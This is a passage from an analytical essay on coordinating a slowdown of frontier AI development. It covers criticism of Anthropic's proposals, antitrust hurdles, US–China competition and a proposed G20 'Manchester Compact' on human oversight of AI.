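*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, noting that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would be worth more to Anthropic than to a company trying to catch up. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress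 to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals also met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

Competition law makes it harder for companies to agree to slow down, because courts may treat such an agreement as a conspiracy to restrict supply. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Hanley and Rao, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

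If a company expected a joint slowdown to bring legal costs of 1, R would fall from 4 to 3, the same as T. The company would then hold back only if it were certain that its rivals would too. The lawsuit could also discourage executives from saying publicly that they would slow down if others did, although such statements may be how rivals learn that restraint is possible. A law requiring every company to wait would avoid much of this problem, because the companies would not need to agree with each other. It would also let legislators choose the limit, which partly answers Karpf.

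An American law would not bind Chinese companies. In *America First*, mtslive asks whether the United States could slow down alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. If China could not catch up during an American slowdown, S would be high and Washington would not need to trust Beijing much. But in late 2026 the best Chinese models were only a few months behind on several public tests, so a long American slowdown would be risky unless China's progress slowed too.

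### The Manchester Compact

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

Adding members need not make restraint harder, since most of the G20 is not close to building the most advanced AI. If each of the 20 other members could ruin the agreement, a state with a threshold of 2/3 would need to be 98 percent sure of each one's restraint. Most members matter more as suppliers of chip technology, hosts for data centers and sources of inspectors. The AI Futures Project likewise wants its agreement to eventually include every country that controls a major AI program or part of the chip supply chain.

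Suppliers could make cheating less attractive by refusing to sell to a country that broke a limit, if they were willing to lose the business. Washington and Beijing might also both trust inspectors from a third country more than evaluators chosen by an American company. The proposed compact would not limit the pace of development, so signing it would not in itself commit a country to slow down. Its independent checks could still make a later limit safer to accept, if they covered the American and Chinese laboratories that would be racing.
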